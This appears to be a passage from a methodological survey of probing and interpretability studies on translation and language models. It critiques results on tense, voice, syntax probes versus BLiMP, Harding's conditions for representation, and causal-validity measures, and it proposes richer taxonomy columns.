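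The error counts in the same paper suggest another explanation, which the last column of the table illustrates. In the French test with all verbs, only 143 of the 419 translations counted as wrong had the imparfait in place of the passé composé or the reverse. The other 276 presumably contained a different tense or a verb form that the automatic scoring did not recognise. In Spanish, Vanmassenhove and colleagues noticed that the network often used a third past tense, which their scoring did not cover. Among translations that did contain one of the two tenses, the network produced the right one about as often as the probe did. A gap of four or five points remains in two French test sets of medium difficulty, so the network may lose some information, but probably much less than the 12-point gap between 91% and 79% suggests.

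The probe's 91% should also be compared with something stronger than always guessing the more common tense. Many verbs appear mostly in one tense, so a probe that recognised the verb could do well without any information about the rest of the sentence. On the hardest French verbs, where knowing the verb helps least, the probe beat the baseline by only 4.5 points. An older kind of translation system, which has no sentence vector and works from a table of short phrases, chose the French tense correctly almost as often as the network (77.9% against 79.1%).

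The second study is Cífka and Bojar (2018), *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* A translation network with attention normally has no single vector for the sentence, because the decoder can draw on every word. Cífka and Bojar built versions in which several attention heads summarise the sentence in a vector of fixed size, and the decoder receives only this vector. They tested the vectors on ten classification tasks, such as sentiment and type of question, and on measures of whether sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. For the systems that translated into Czech, most of these scores correlated negatively with translation quality, −0.57 on average. Belinkov and Glass take this to suggest that good translation systems may not be learning certain sentence meanings.

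The number of heads may account for much of the correlation. In three Czech systems that differed only in this number, the BLEU score rose from 14.8 with one head to 17.1 with four and 18.4 with eight, while average accuracy on the classification tasks fell from 73.4% to 70.8% and 70.0%. Cífka and Bojar found that the heads divide a sentence into stretches of roughly equal length. When a passive paraphrase moves the object to the front, the same phrase ends up in a different part of the vector, so the two sentences look less alike even though both vectors may contain the full meaning. Among the five Czech systems with one head or none, the correlation between BLEU and average accuracy is positive (0.63). Five systems are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that better translation comes with worse representation of meaning.

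Belinkov and Glass cite a 2018 finding by Artetxe and colleagues that a linear transformation of word embeddings can bring out information that is less apparent in the original vectors. A low score may therefore reflect how a network arranges information more than how much it contains. Either way, the tasks in Cífka and Bojar's study are mostly about opinion and meaning, so its result would be poor evidence about grammar.

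### Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested the relation between probes and behaviour far more broadly, using 32 open models with 14 million to eight billion parameters. Twenty-one of the models process text from left to right, seven are bidirectional and four have separate encoders and decoders. If probes measure what models have learned about syntax, a model whose vectors yield better syntax trees should also do better on minimal pairs.

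They trained three syntax probes on newspaper text:

- Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which predicts the number of links between two words in the tree.
- An orthogonal version of it, which may only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each dimension.
- A head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of the link right.

The fourth was the control probe for distances between GloVe vectors. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether it ignored context by taking 500 words, each in ten different sentences, and found that its output for a given word hardly varied.

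They chose the best layer of each model on newspaper text and then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. With $x_1$ for a model's probe score and $y$ for the share of minimal pairs it gets right, they fitted

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \varepsilon$$

across the 32 models, and then added the control probe's score $x_2$ as a second predictor. A slope $\beta_1$ of 0.5 would mean that models with a probe score ten points higher get five points more on the minimal pairs. The table gives the slopes, with p-values in brackets. For single phenomena, the p-values are corrected for the number of tests. Agarwal and colleagues count 13 phenomena because they list s-selection separately from argument structure.

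| Phenomenon | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head-word probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.13 (0.12) | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.13 (0.17) |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.17 (0.002) | 0.10 (1.00) | 0.03 (1.00) |
| Binding | 0.40 (0.11) | 0.43 (0.08) | 0.53 (0.06) | 0.12 (1.00) |
| Ellipsis | −0.42 (0.11) | −0.38 (0.30) | −0.11 (1.00) | −0.13 (1.00) |
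| NPI licensing | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.33 (0.62) | 0.25 (1.00) | 0.09 (1.00) |
| S-selection | −0.25 (0.24) | −0.22 (0.73) | −0.20 (1.00) | −0.45 (0.14) |
| Island effects | 0.48 (0.45) | 0.42 (1.00) | 0.39 (1.00) | 0.20 (1.00) |
| Filler–gap | −0.03 (1.00) | −0.10 (1.00) | −0.13 (1.00) | −0.19 (1.00) |
| Quantifiers | 0.27 (1.00) | 0.30 (1.00) | 0.43 (1.00) | 0.23 (1.00) |
| Determiner–noun agreement | −0.06 (1.00) | −0.09 (1.00) | −0.10 (1.00) | −0.04 (1.00) |
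| Argument structure | 0.20 (1.00) | 0.17 (1.00) | 0.03 (1.00) | 0.21 (1.00) |
| Control and raising | 0.12 (1.00) | 0.17 (1.00) | 0.24 (1.00) | 0.16 (1.00) |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 (1.00) | −0.12 (1.00) | −0.21 (1.00) | −0.34 (0.18) |
| Irregular forms | −0.05 (1.00) | −0.09 (1.00) | −0.12 (1.00) | 0.29 (0.009) |

On the whole benchmark, the structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted for the number of predictors), the orthogonal probe's 4% and the head-word probe's none. Two of the three syntax probes significantly predicted anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"), and none significantly predicted anything else. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, predicted irregular verb forms about as well. Isolated findings do warrant caution, but adding the control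 to the regression barely changed the slope for anaphor agreement, so the general quality of a model's vectors, as the control measures it, does not explain the result.

Many links in a whole syntax tree are irrelevant to a given minimal pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore chose four difficult sets of minimal pairs, two on agreement and two on filler–gap dependencies, and examined only the link that should decide the answer. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this is the link between "prints" and "aggravate". They counted the structural probe and the model as agreeing if the probe found the link and the model preferred the right verb, or if both failed. For most models, the two agreed on only 40 to 60% of the sentences in three of the four sets.

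Another analysis compared sentences within each model. If good syntax trees help a model judge grammaticality, the probe should recover better trees for the sentence pairs that the model gets right than for those it gets wrong. In 41 of BLiMP's 67 sets, no model showed a significant difference in this direction. At least five models showed one in only eight sets.

### What the null result rules out

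Agarwal and colleagues' results are too uncertain to support their conclusion that probe accuracy does not predict grammatical performance at all. For the structural probe and the whole of BLiMP, the results correspond to a correlation of about 0.28 across 32 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. This interval is too narrow because it treats the models as independent, although four are versions of GPT-2 and four are Pythia models trained on the same text.

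Correcting for 13 tests makes a relation for any single phenomenon even harder to detect. The strongest result needs a correlation of about 0.5 to be significant, so binding, at about 0.45 for the structural probe, did not pass. For subject–verb agreement, however, the estimate is −0.20 and the upper end of the interval is about 0.16, so a strong positive relation is unlikely. Researchers use agreement more often than any other phenomenon to argue that models need syntax.

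The agreement of 40 to 60% on critical links is harder to interpret than it looks. If the probe finds the link in a share $a$ of the sentences and the model passes a share $b$ of the pairs, two unrelated outcomes would agree in

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the cases. Suppose that the probe finds half of the links and the model passes 90% of the pairs. Unrelated outcomes would agree 50% of the time, and even the closest possible relation could raise this only to 60%. It would be more informative to report how often a model passes when the probe finds the link and how often it passes when the probe does not. The comparison of trees within each model comes closer to this, although a model that gets 98% of a set right leaves only 20 failures to compare.

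Differences between models also cannot show whether any one of them uses syntax. All 32 models could rely on the link between "prints" and "aggravate" but store it in forms that a linear probe reads with varying success, so their probe scores would vary for reasons unrelated to their grammar. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions and argue that there was no correlation to investigate further. But an intervention can reveal a causal role within a model even when scores across models are uncorrelated. For instance, Arora and colleagues intervened along directions that linear probes had found and changed which verbs Pythia models preferred.

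The study does give good reason not to rank models by probe scores. The practical way to find out which of two models handles English agreement better is to test both on minimal pairs. Agarwal and colleagues expect the same to hold for other languages. This is plausible but untested, and a language with freer word order and more inflection might give a different result.

### Training data, checkpoints and repeated runs

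A label such as "NMT states" does not identify the network's training text, which can change the property under study. Vanmassenhove and colleagues extracted the French translations of English verbs from three collections of text. The translation of "promised" was in the imparfait in 20.6% of cases in news, 6.1% in European Parliament debates and 1.1% in film subtitles. The task of a probe for French past tense would differ between the collections, because the share of the more common tense and the information needed to predict the tense would both change.

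Cífka and Bojar's results also depended on the set-up. In the Czech systems, trained on 57 million sentence pairs, the number of heads had an average correlation of −0.81 with the quality of the vectors. In the German systems, trained on 410,000 pairs based on image captions, it was only −0.18. The two sets of systems differed in language, amount of text and kind of text, so nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

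Tables also rarely indicate how far a network had been trained. Barez and colleagues describe how induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, appear abruptly during training, at the same time as the model gets sharply better at using its context. One team could therefore correctly report finding no induction heads in an early checkpoint, while another finds them in the finished model.

Repeating an experiment on other models or with another probe is just as important. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker and colleagues in which removing the information a probe had identified changed a model's behaviour predictably, but not reliably across models or probes. Voita and Titov had already found that changing only the random seed could reverse which of two ELMo layers gave a probe higher accuracy.

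The type of classifier can affect which properties seem well represented. Belinkov and Glass report that deeper classifiers generally score higher without changing the ranking of models. But Conneau and colleagues found in 2018 that the gain is largest for properties that require more detailed linguistic knowledge, such as the depth of the syntax tree. A comparison of how well a model represents tree depth and sentence length therefore depends on the classifier, but SM1 labels both shallow and deep classifiers "classification".

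The component column has a similar problem. Belinkov describes a 2020 study by Tamkin and colleagues, who gave some of a model's layers random weights and then trained the whole model on the probe's task. The layers that mattered most for learning the task were not always those with the best probe scores. Where a property appears to be located can therefore depend on the method.

Finally, selective reporting is harder to notice without a results column. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers choose favourable examples and leave out negative results, and readers can easily assume that all the studies listed under a property found it.

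### Harding's conditions for a representation

The most important thing the classifications leave out is how strong a claim each study supports. In machine learning, any vector of activations counts as a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that stands for something and helps explain what a system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that many explanations of language models depend on the stricter sense, and sets out what researchers would have to show to justify using it.

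Her framework divides a system at the point under study. An upstream part turns the input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and a downstream part turns this vector into the output:

$$S(s) = S_{\mathrm{Dec}}(h(s)), \qquad h(s) = S_{\mathrm{Enc}}(s).$$

For a transformer, the upstream part could be the first six layers and the downstream part the rest. If $D$ is a set of inputs that make up a task, the activations $h(D)$ represent a property $Z$ if they meet the three conditions behind Ayonrinde and Jaburi's tests: they carry information about $Z$, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the vector for a particular input could in principle misrepresent $Z$.

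The third condition is the least familiar, and Harding introduces it because researchers also want to explain errors. Her example is a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has an internal state that normally marks parts of speech, affects the judgement, and is wrong in this case. The researcher could test the explanation by changing the state from "verb" to "noun", much as Giulianelli and colleagues corrected grammatical number, and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence. The error alone would not establish the explanation, since BERT might also reject the sentence because "danced waltzes" is a rare phrase.

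Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient, because philosophers disagree about the details. She considers it reasonable to treat them as a rough test in experiments on language models.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition as Harding, but drops the misrepresentation condition and objects to tying representation to one task. If a model represents grammatical number, this should help explain its behaviour in many tasks, from choosing verbs to translating pronouns. That objection has force for a general theory, but Harding's version is better for a survey. An experiment tests only certain tasks, and a table that names them lets readers see how general the evidence is.

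*Use and usability* (2026) compares concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science without choosing one definition. It uses "internal state" as a neutral term for activations that may or may not qualify as representations. Surveys could easily do the same. For example, a column headed "internal state examined" would not imply that the state represents the property in the next column.

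### Five dimensions of evaluation

Harding's conditions concern what a researcher may conclude about one internal state. Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework for judging methods and findings, with five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. For a probe, one would compare the weights it gives to different neurons with the effects of changing those neurons.
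- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, for example the share of sentences on which they have a noticeable effect. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, a paraphrase of the input or a slightly different setting.
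- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people who have seen the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who have not.

One measure of stability, sensitivity, divides the range of a result across settings by its average. For the three part-of-speech probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, sensitivity is 0.001 for accuracy and 1.37 for selectivity. Accuracy is therefore far more stable than selectivity, and a survey that reported only one of them would be misleading.

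For causal validity, let $B$ be a behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement, that researchers test on a set of prompts $x$. Let $M$ be a score for the output, $S$ the identified components and $\bar S$ all the others. The notation $f_{S \leftarrow \tilde h}$ stands for the model with the activations of $S$ replaced by reference values. The average effect of this replacement is

$$s(S,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\big[M(f(x)) - M(f_{S\leftarrow\tilde h}(x))\big],$$

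and the three measures are

$$\mathrm{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(f_{S\leftarrow\tilde h}(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(f(x))]},$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(f_{\bar S\leftarrow\tilde h}(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(f(x))]},$$

$$\mathrm{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}.$$

The sum in the last formula runs over the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

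Suppose a researcher suspects that two attention heads and a neuron handle subject-verb agreement. The score $M$ is the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and the intact model averages 0.40. Replacing the three components lowers the average to 0.10, and replacing everything else lowers it to 0.28. Necessity is then $1 - 0.10/0.40 = 0.75$ and sufficiency is $0.28/0.40 = 0.70$. Replacing the three components also lowers the score for "this" and "these" by 0.05 and the score for "himself" and "themselves" by 0.15. The agreement score fell by 0.30, so specificity is $0.30/(0.30+0.05+0.15) = 0.60$. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with the values for random sets of the same number of components.

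These numbers depend heavily on decisions that the formulas leave open. Removing the reflexives from the control behaviours would raise specificity to 0.86 without any change to the model. The choice of score also matters, because a score of zero should mean that the model performs at chance. If $M$ were accuracy on minimal pairs and the intervention reduced it from 90% to 50%, necessity would be only 0.44, even though the model would have fallen to chance and lost the ability entirely. If $M$ were the difference in probability, a model that came to prefer the wrong verb would have a negative score, and necessity would exceed 1.

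Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only reasonable ones, that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. They still recommend that researchers report all five, including unfavourable results, failures and comparisons with simple baselines. Most of the older work in survey tables could supply only a few of these figures. An empty cell would still be useful in a survey, because it would distinguish a test nobody ran from one that gave a poor result.

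### A row with more columns

The voice experiment by Shi and colleagues is an example of what a fuller entry could contain. The first three lines below follow SM1, restricted to one property. The remaining lines are illustrative and are not part of Belinkov and Glass's classification.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | RNN states |
| Property | Voice (active or passive) |
| Method | Classification |
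| Type of probe and its data | Logistic regression; 9,000 training and 1,000 test sentences |
| Original model and its training | LSTM encoder of an English–French translation system, after training |
| Result | Positive: 92.8% correct |
| Comparison | 82.8% for always answering "active"; 82.7% for a network trained to copy English |
| Stability | Standard error of about 0.8 points from the size of the test set; this does not cover retraining the network |
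| Intervention | None on the vectors in this test |
| Output | No test of whether the translations preserved voice |
| Claim supported | A linear probe can extract voice from this encoder; use remains open |

The line on output comes from Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who point out that Shi and colleagues did not examine the effect on translation. They also suspect that the encoder merely preserves English word forms, since the passive always contains a form of "be". The line on comparison weakens this suspicion, because the probe failed on the copying network even though that network also preserved the word forms. Training on translation seems to have made voice easier to extract, which a reader would not guess from the original three columns.

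The illustration covers one property, while SM1 has a single row for all five that Shi and colleagues studied. Tense and part of speech would need separate entries because their comparisons and results differ. A table of this kind could easily grow from 42 rows to more than 100.

One might object that a taxonomy is only an index. Like a library catalogue, it helps readers find work without recording whether the arguments are sound, and people who look up studies of tense can judge the evidence for themselves. An index that graded studies would become outdated whenever standards changed, and its compilers would often disagree, as Harding and her critic do about misrepresentation.

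This is a good argument against grades such as "strong" and "weak", which readers could not check, but it is much less convincing against the other columns. The baseline, the score and the presence of an intervention are facts about an experiment, just as the component and the method are. Deciding which claim the experiment supports does require judgement, but a compiler could list the tests performed instead, such as extraction, removal or patching. Few people read every paper behind a table with dozens of rows, and if the only entry is "voice, classification", many will assume that the network represents voice and uses it.

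The work of compiling a table is a better reason for keeping it short. Even Graichen and colleagues' 32-variable database does not record interventions for every study. If there is room for only three more columns, the most useful would be the result, the comparison and whether anyone intervened. These would distinguish Qian and colleagues' weak correlations with syntactic depth from Shi and colleagues' success with voice. Readers would still have to open the paper to learn that the Spanish translations often contained a third past tense.
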